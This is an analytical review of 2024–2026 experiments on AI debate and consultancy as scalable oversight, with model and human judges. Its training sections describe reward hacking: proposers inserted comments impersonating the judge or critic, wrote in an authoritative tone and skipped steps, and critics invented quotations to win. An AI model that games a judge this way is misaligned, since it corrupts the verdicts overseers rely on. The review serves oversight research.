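Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of copying by comparing the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. The figures were 90.3% and 56.4% for gpt-oss, and 77.5% and 52.2% for the smaller Qwen pair. The team concluded that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", even though the prompts had told the judges to verify everything.

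That conclusion may go too far. When the critic was wrong, a judge that copied every verdict would get no cases right, but these judges got about half right. Critics also tend to fail on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. But the results do weaken the paper's second condition, since a judge can write out a careful check and still examine only what the critic pointed to. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest drop of the three judges, although the reviewer had credited it with checking almost every correct verdict.

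None of the four formats showed the judge only "agree" or "disagree", without reasons. Such a condition would show how much the arguments add to the critic's opinion. If the opinion alone helped as much, the gain would depend on the critic being honest as well as capable, and would disappear if the critic tried to mislead the judge. Critics here had no incentive to mislead, because the instructions rewarded them for assessing the solution correctly.

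### One critique was enough

Removing the speeches that followed the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference to the successful pairings. Judges reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections but did not improve its macro-F1.

Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not help, and both results are evidence against the 2018 account of how a dispute narrows. The results may partly reflect the choice of problems. In the tree debate, the critic went straight to the faulty limit, so there was nothing left to narrow. A disagreement about a long proof might need several steps. The team did not train models to debate, and notes that rebuttals could become more useful if developers did.

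Adding a second consultant did not reliably help the judge. On the two Qwen pairings, the team tried double consultancy, in which two consultants solved the problem separately and each defended their own solution. Macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher than with one consultant for the larger judge, a difference that could easily be chance, and 5.6 points lower for the smaller one. Double consultancy had done much better on hidden-text questions, but there the consultants defended opposite answers to the same question, so each argument was relevant to judging the other. In the programming experiment, the second consultant never examined the first one's solution, so it could not point out errors in it.

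### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 competition mathematics problems and reported that debate now helped in five of eight combinations of models and task. The two new successes were the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. Both are gains over consultancy, and in mathematics consultancy did unusually badly:

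| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did after a debate, so its gain of about 6 points over consultancy came entirely from avoiding the harm that a one-sided defence did. The larger Qwen pair gained about 15 points over consultancy but about 5 over the solution alone, and the smallest judge did worse with a debate than without one. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate produced one modest gain in mathematics, in addition to the three in code and logic.

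Elasky and colleagues initially left mathematics out because models often reached the correct final answer through invalid steps, even on olympiad problems published only months before. In those cases, a critic who points out a real error can lead the judge to the wrong verdict, because the answer key covers only the final result.

These experiments followed a February 2026 report by Elasky and Nakasako that debate did worse than consultancy in most of 16 conditions. Sometimes both debaters defended wrong solutions, and the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had given without any speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. The team later traced much of the trouble to the benchmark, BigCodeBench. When they reviewed its 1,140 programming tasks, they found ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 57% of them.

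The team then changed the format and discarded several datasets because the answer keys were unreliable or the problems too easy. These changes were sensible, but they mean the positive results come from a design the team reached after earlier designs had failed. A replication by another group, with new models and the same design, would be stronger evidence than a lower p-value on the existing data.

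All the positive results also come from self-contained problems, because the team tested no recall questions.

### Debates about places that do not exist

In April 2026, a researcher on a small budget tested debate where the judge could neither work out the facts nor remember them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, histories and quarrels. It also wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which could not read the descriptions, was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

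These are hidden-text questions, but without verified quotes. The judge could instead put a limited number of factual claims to another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each figure in the table is the share of debates won by the side defending the wrong answer:

| Judge | No checks | One check | Two checks | Five checks | Twenty checks |
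|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was right 98.1% of the time when it could not check any claims. This is surprising because Khan and colleagues' judge became less accurate without verified quotes. Even more surprisingly, both judges did worse when they could check a few claims.

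The researcher read the debates in which a judge had been right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. The first, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, was a reply of "no" when the judge asked about a claim by the honest side that was true or nearly true. One judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description stated that it had paid and did not mention a dispute, so "not addressed" would have been a reasonable reply. The judge was told "no" and lost confidence in the honest debater.

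The second accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, received the reply "yes", and took this as support for that side's whole case.

The first cause is partly a fault in the checking system, which a more careful design could reduce. The second cause would remain even with perfect replies, because a judge that can check only one or two claims has to know which ones matter. With twenty checks, the judge reached no wrong verdicts, but the researcher tried this in only 39 debates. The error rate without checks would produce fewer than one wrong verdict on average in that many debates, so the result does not show that twenty checks are better than none.

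Each of the other budgets was tested in 318 debates, three per question. The larger judge's rise from 1.9% to about 9% is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could be chance.

The 98.1% is much harder to interpret, because the experiment had no baseline in which the judge answered alone. The judge may have been able to identify the correct answer just by comparing the candidate answers. For example, one question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The correct answer includes the year in which iron output overtook the earlier output of bronze and a figure of 60% for a rival's loss of toll revenue, while the wrong answer contains no figures. A judge that had never heard of the country could reasonably prefer the more specific answer without any debate.

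The dishonest debater also lied badly. In the sample debate on that question, it accepted that iron output had overtaken bronze and that the rival had lost revenue, and argued only that these facts mattered less than they seemed. It never denied the figures or invented others, though doing so should be the most dangerous strategy when nobody can check. The result shows that a judge can side with the truth when the dishonest debater concedes the main facts, but it provides little evidence about a debater that makes up a consistent alternative history.

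### Letting the debaters change their minds

By 2026, some researchers were questioning the debate format itself, as Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) did in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing debate with a discussion in which both models try to find the right answer and may change their answers.

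Their experiment also gives the clearest figures from 2026 for debate on hard factual questions. They used multiple-choice questions, without any source text, from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to be difficult for the best models. Two models answered each question, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one of them was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

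| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and all the options | 19.6% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A debate between them | 49.2% |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |

The arguments in the debates added nothing on average. Judges scored almost 30 points higher with a debate than alone, but the debate also narrowed their choice from all the options to two, one of which was always correct. Flipping a coin between those two would score 50%, which accounts for the whole gain. Judges did better when they read the same two models' cases without any exchange between the models, so the rebuttals may have lowered accuracy.

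The average combines very different results. On GPQA, debate raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to between 64% and 69%, depending on the pair of debaters. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge scored 33% to 35%, so it usually sided with the wrong debater or rejected both.

The discussion format did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and dataset. In each round, the two models looked for the crux of their disagreement, a particular claim or step, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

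This leaves the judge with almost nothing to do. Its accuracy is essentially that of whatever the two models agree on, so the format is closer to the discussions between models that are also called debate than to supervision. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and warn that they may agree on a wrong answer. The average of 62.1% was also slightly below the 64.6% that a judge would have scored by always trusting the better model of each pair. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, that strategy no longer worked. Discussion then averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the discussions did help the models find the truth.

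These exams often depend on facts that the judge cannot derive, so the contrast with the programming and logic results fits the distinction between self-contained and recall questions. But the judges also differed, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B may have been too weak to follow the arguments. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths on the GPT-4o and Claude debates, the weakest did better with discussion, by 6.3 points on average, while the stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate. The failure on exam questions may therefore be partly due to weak judges rather than missing facts. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give the same judge and debaters both kinds of question.

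## 2024 to August 2026: training debaters to win

The 2018 proposal is about training models to debate, but nearly all the experiments so far used models without that training. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, suspect that many people in AI safety have heard of AI debate without realising that the proposal involves training. After their weak results in 2024, Kenton and colleagues offered the lack of training as a reason for optimism. An untrained model may overlook a flaw it could have found, or concede, because it has not been rewarded for winning.

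### From verdict to reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's verdicts can be used to train a model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating that people do in RLHF. As in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the same model plays proposer and critic, and a weaker model judges whether the proposer's answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, because its verdicts vary, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. If it gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

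The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm compares their rewards. Suppose four solutions earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like the first and less likely to write solutions like the last. This repeats over thousands of problems. The judge stays the same throughout, and training uses no answer key.

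After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in an online account of the study with the same title. These experiments therefore mainly measure the proposer's accuracy, whereas the earlier ones measured the judge's.

A proposer can increase its reward by solving more problems or by making its wrong solutions more convincing. If a judge approves 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a correct solution gets 0.4 more reward on average than a wrong one. If a confident tone raises those approval rates to 85% and 70%, the difference falls to 0.15. The tone also works on every problem and is easier to learn than mathematics. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting high reward this way without doing the task well. A critic that points out real errors could lower the approval rate for wrong solutions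 and widen the difference again.

Training debaters to win depends on the judge being able to tell a real error from an invented one. If a judge knows nothing about the melting points of tungsten and rhenium, it will approve true and false figures equally often, so only the presentation can affect the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that learn from their own ratings without a reference answer. This training assumes that a model's ratings track correctness, and Zhou found that they do not.

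### Trained debaters and hidden stories

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters on QuALITY's hidden-text questions made the judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to give realistic confidence levels. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that debater's side at the end of the debate.

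The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the versions that had only imitated earlier debates (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not make it more accurate. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories, which probably explains some of the gain. The judge was just as accurate after single-turn debates, which is further evidence that the rebuttals contributed little.

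On a closed question, debaters can improve only by finding better arguments, or at least ones the judge thinks are better, because quoting more does not help.

### What honesty earns

Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to what training will encourage, since a judge that simply trusts a usually correct model scores well but rewards lies just as generously. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* therefore proposes a measure called the agent score difference, which compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

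agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical judge:

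| Method | p_true | p_false | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing whatever the model says | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Answering alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Debate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

In consultancy, this judge leans towards whichever answer the consultant defends, so the consultant loses little by lying. A judge that answers alone ignores the model completely but still gives it more reason to be honest, because the judge is usually right and the model does best by agreeing with it. When two identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever of them is honest, so the probabilities add up to 1. The measure is equivalent to the judge's own score only when they do.

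The paper tests the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models arguing. This test uses a different scoring rule, under which the difference equals 2 × (p_true − p_false), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for answering alone and between 0.28 and 0.37 for consultancy.

Debate again beat consultancy mostly because consultancy did so badly. The scores convert back to an average probability of about 81% on the correct answer when the judge answered alone, and 85% or 86% after a simultaneous debate. With only 100 problems, some of that four- or five-point gain could be luck.

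These models were also untrained and argued for whichever side the researchers gave them. Their scores show which way a judge's verdicts would push a model at the start of training. The incentives might be quite different for a model that has learned the judge's weaknesses over thousands of problems.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and their team at DeepMind followed a model through that process, training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on self-contained, competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training began slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

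The team compared debate with two other sources of reward. One was a baseline in which the judge rated the proposer's solution without a critique. The other used an answer key instead of the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
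| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). At the baseline's peak, a judge that could solve only two-thirds of the problems had helped the proposer improve by at least six points without a critic, and debate added two more.

After the peak, the baseline proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The judge's verdicts with debate also kept matching the answer key about as well as before, while in the baseline they steadily became less reliable.

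Debate's practical advantage is therefore larger than the table shows. The team could find the baseline's peak accuracy only because they had the answers. A developer training on questions without known answers would not know when to stop, and might continue long after accuracy had begun to fall.

The two-point difference at the peak is less certain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The 45% is a ratio of two small differences, and the upper limit comes from a single training run, so the true share could easily be nearer 30% or 60%.

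The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. These differences alone could delay reward hacking. They probably don't explain the whole result, because the debaters had apparently learned most of what they were going to learn by about 40% of the way through training. After that point, later versions gained no consistent advantage over slightly earlier ones. A baseline run with the lower learning rate would give a cleaner comparison.

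### How the models fooled the judge

Without a real critic, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions that pretended to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. It also skipped steps, wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Similarly, one judge in the spring 2026 experiments had checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

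In the debates, the impersonation did not take hold, although the proposer still took shortcuts. The critic found real gaps in the proposer's reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and put truth ahead of winning. They often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because they earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Critics told to argue as strongly as possible against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

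Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's solutions improve. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts are. But they were disappointed by the critics they got, which used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of a catastrophic flaw.

The team had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words to get its results. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of hacking unless developers restrict the players. But explaining a subtle error in a long derivation may take more than 150 words.

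Another result suggests why reward hacking is so easy to learn. Models trained on the answer key earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when a judge provided the reward. The researchers think this is because a mathematical technique helps with only some problems, while a judge's weaknesses tend to be the same on every problem, so a model that finds a way to impress the judge can use it on new problems too.

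### A weaker judge and one more reply

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The proposer's accuracy held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also answer the critique. With that reply, training with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

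This is some of the better evidence that rebuttals can help. Extra rounds had made no measurable difference in most earlier experiments, and they added nothing here with the normal judge. A judge that can work out the answer may not need the proposer's reply, because it relies less on the exchange than a judge that can't.

The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. This was not much like the careful narrowing of a dispute that Irving and colleagues had imagined. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than when it read only the critique. The reply may have helped mainly by exposing the critic's false claims, which the judge could check against the problem and solution in front of it.

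In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. During training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic, because correct solutions received higher rewards. The team calls this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

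### Winning the judge over to the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the team checked whether the critic was capable of doing better. They trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly stating whether the proposer's answer was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. This required it to support correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

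The model could therefore learn to recognise the truth much faster than it could learn to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge too reluctant to change its first impression, but they have not tested either explanation. They conclude that persuading the judge of the truth is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots, and that this limits how much debate can achieve.

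The rules may add to the difficulty because the judge assesses only the final answer. That answer can be right despite a faulty step, as in Elasky and colleagues' mathematics problems. Even after the critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. The 2018 theory relies on the judge never having to do this.

### Do critics need training?

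Wells and colleagues trained smaller models on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Training with debate raised the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems more than training with consultancy, in which the judge read only the proposal, but less than training with an answer key. The debaters also learned to exploit the judge, and its verdicts became less accurate even as the proposer's solutions improved.

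Those two trends are compatible because training depends on which solutions receive more reward. A judge that approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it is still three times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one.

The results come from a single run of each method, and the researchers spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. When they used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, debate no longer had a clear lead, probably because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells's team limited the length of the debaters' reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

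Neither experiment settles whether the critic has to learn along with the proposer. The DeepMind team reports that preliminary debates with critics that did not learn went no better than the baseline, and concludes that training both together is essential. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) suggests otherwise. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scores every pair. To imitate training, the researchers then select the solutions that do best with the judge.

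Selecting solutions to programming problems for the judge's approval alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this and raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques, to imitate a critic trained to win, made no measurable difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 problems, so they could have missed a modest effect.

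The two findings could both be right. Arcadia Alignment chose the best solution to each problem separately, so the proposer could not learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. In real training it can, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter a new trick. Whether the critic must also improve matters because, in the 2018 theory, honesty comes from competition between debaters that both improve. If any competent critic works just as well, the benefit comes from giving the judge a second opinion, and developers could avoid training a model to attack correct answers.

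### The missing recall questions

Experiments that train debaters have produced better evidence for debate on self-contained questions than most earlier experiments did. Adding a critic can keep a weak judge's verdicts useful for longer and make the proposer somewhat more accurate, at least when the developer constrains the critic. The gains are modest, and the largest study found them with one family of models on one type of mathematics.

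None of these studies trained debaters on recall questions without a source. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 report by George and colleagues, whose debaters had no training in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites the report as preliminary evidence that GPT-3.5 can supervise GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions.

The mathematics results may not carry over to facts such as melting points, which the judge has no way to check as it could a disputed sum. If the judge rewards true and false figures equally, the agent score difference is zero and further training can improve only the debaters' delivery. Limiting the critic to 100 words would not help much, because a false number takes only a few words to state.

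Training might still help where the judge partly remembers something relevant, such as the light-bulb filaments, if proposers learned to mention it. It is not yet known whether they would learn this before they learned to sound authoritative.

Researchers could test it with the DeepMind design and an existing set of exam questions, using the answer key only to measure the results. They would need to interpret accuracy differently, because training on some facts does not teach a model other facts, so even training on the answer key might produce little improvement on new questions. They would learn more from whether a model that starts out giving correct answers still gives them after thousands of debates before a judge who cannot check them.

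Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to turn instead to tasks such as open-ended research and judging the quality of writing, where answers are not simply right or wrong. They suggest using a more powerful model in place of an answer key to measure progress.

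## 2025 to October 2026: human judges and what they believed beforehand

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI, but most judges of closed questions so far have been language models. People had reached 88% accuracy on hidden-text questions, but those debates included verified quotes. In 2025 and 2026, three teams tested people without verified quotes on questions of law, medicine, science and technology. Although people rarely have opinions about a story they have never read, they often have opinions on these subjects before a debate begins.

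### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues told their participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on exactly 75% of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would get the same score. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They could not consult outside sources. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This was the closest either experiment came to a debate, although neither argument included a rebuttal of the other.

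Participants got 55% right by themselves. After the conversation, those who had read the arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did better than the model alone.

The arguments did seem to help when the model's answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that participants who had read both sides were more accurate on those questions (p < 0.001), and trusted the model less in general. Someone who started at even odds would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. But each person saw only one question that the model got wrong, and the team had not planned this comparison. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges, which makes the result more believable.

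The team also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that lied consistently would give people fewer such chances.

### Twenty minutes of searching

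For the second experiment, the team hired 106 freelancers and let them research the questions online. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes on research without using other AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options.

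People with these suggestions got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. Roughly 1,700 hours of research produced about the same accuracy as accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. One explained that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

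Access to evidence is therefore not enough if the judge doesn't know what to look for. A full debate might have helped where these suggestions failed, because the opponent has a reason to find the contradicting evidence. Recchia and colleagues did not test full debate, and they limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried.

However, they do hold other experiments to a demanding standard, that of beating open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. They knew of no published test in which any special method helped people supervise a leading model better than open consultancy did. The two debate experiments that follow don't meet this standard because they used ordinary consultancy.

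### Arguing about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again.

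From 650 people surveyed, the team chose 34 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. This table shows accuracy before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

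Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which the abstract describes as a larger benefit for mainstream judges. That difference arises entirely because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled mainstream judges more easily than sceptics. When judges had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges ended with the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Prior belief therefore affected how people responded to a single consultant much more than how they responded to a debate.

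Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is probably inflated by the study's design. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The team then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. They started out only slightly more accurate, but careful readers may learn more from any set of arguments.

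These questions were not quite closed either, because the debaters could cite a collection of web pages, some accurate and some misleading, that the judges could not open. As in the story experiments, the debaters had information the judges lacked, but here the evidence was weaker. GPT-4o had expanded short search results into longer passages for the debaters to cite, so a debater could quote its source exactly and still repeat something the original page did not contain. The team says it took care to keep these passages faithful.

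Rahman and colleagues also used 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Accuracy was steadier with debate than with consultancy, where a wrong consultant often misled the judge. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored about that by calling every claim true.

### Ten discoveries and no sources

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is the clearest test of people on recall questions. Researchers based mainly at the University of Buenos Aires ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without sources, and the participants agreed not to look anything up.

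The team picked ten scientific and technological developments that it expected most people to know little about, including controlled nuclear fusion, exascale supercomputers and mirror-image biological molecules. For each, it wrote one true and one false general statement, such as that people have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. It then wrote ten narrower pairs of statements consistent with the general ones. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and gave up.

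Each participant first chose between the two general statements. The team used this choice to get roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and discarded some responses at random when one group was too large. Participants then chose between two narrower statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate about those statements, and chose again.

Each person's first answer, given alone, is the baseline. Using the same person for both answers removes differences between groups, but no group answered twice without reading anything. People in the consultancy condition also answered twice and did not improve.

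| | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The sixteen-point gain from debate was statistically significant even after the team corrected for the number of tests it ran (p = 0.028). None of the 2024 experiments that compared debate with answering alone found as large a gain on closed questions.

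The debate about supersonic flight suggests how people could gain from a debate without being able to check anything. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Someone who has heard of Concorde can reject that reply from memory, even if they hadn't thought of Concorde when they first answered, but someone who hasn't heard of it would have to decide which debater sounded more reliable.

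### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

The paper tests whether accuracy rose during the debate, but not whether these 92 people's final accuracy was above chance. The calculations in the rest of this part use the paper's published figures but do not appear in it.

After the debate, 53 of the 92 people (57.6%) chose the right statement. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The starting accuracy of 41.3% has an interval of about 31% to 51%, so it isn't clearly below chance either.

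A group that starts below 50% can also improve without learning which side is right. If the debates merely confused everyone into guessing at random, expected accuracy would rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the measured gain. This matters most for the 45 people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below 50%. Accuracy among those with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction.

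The team's best reply is that people changed their minds mostly in the right direction. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). If people had been guessing, the two groups would have switched at about the same rate, and a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

The other experiments in the paper provide a better reply. In two of them, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers can be added to the first group's:

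| What came after the debate | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The combined group started close to 50%, so guessing could not have improved its accuracy much. It finished at 58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%, though the true interval is somewhat wider because many people judged the same questions. Even so, the judges probably learned something from the debates. The gain was about 10 points rather than 16, and it varied a lot between the groups. The headline result came from the group with the lowest starting accuracy, which had the most room to improve.

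Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. People were 9 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, with an interval from about 6 points worse to 24 points better. The consultancy group had started 10 points higher, partly because more of its members held the right general belief, so comparing how much each group's accuracy changed would exaggerate debate's advantage.

### The true side always says yes

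The choice of topics is a separate problem that a larger sample would not solve. In nine of the ten topics, the true general statement is that scientists have made or confirmed something, and in the tenth, on synthetic embryo models, it is that they are making progress. The false statement always denies this. A judge could get every question right by siding with whichever debater said the technology or discovery was real.

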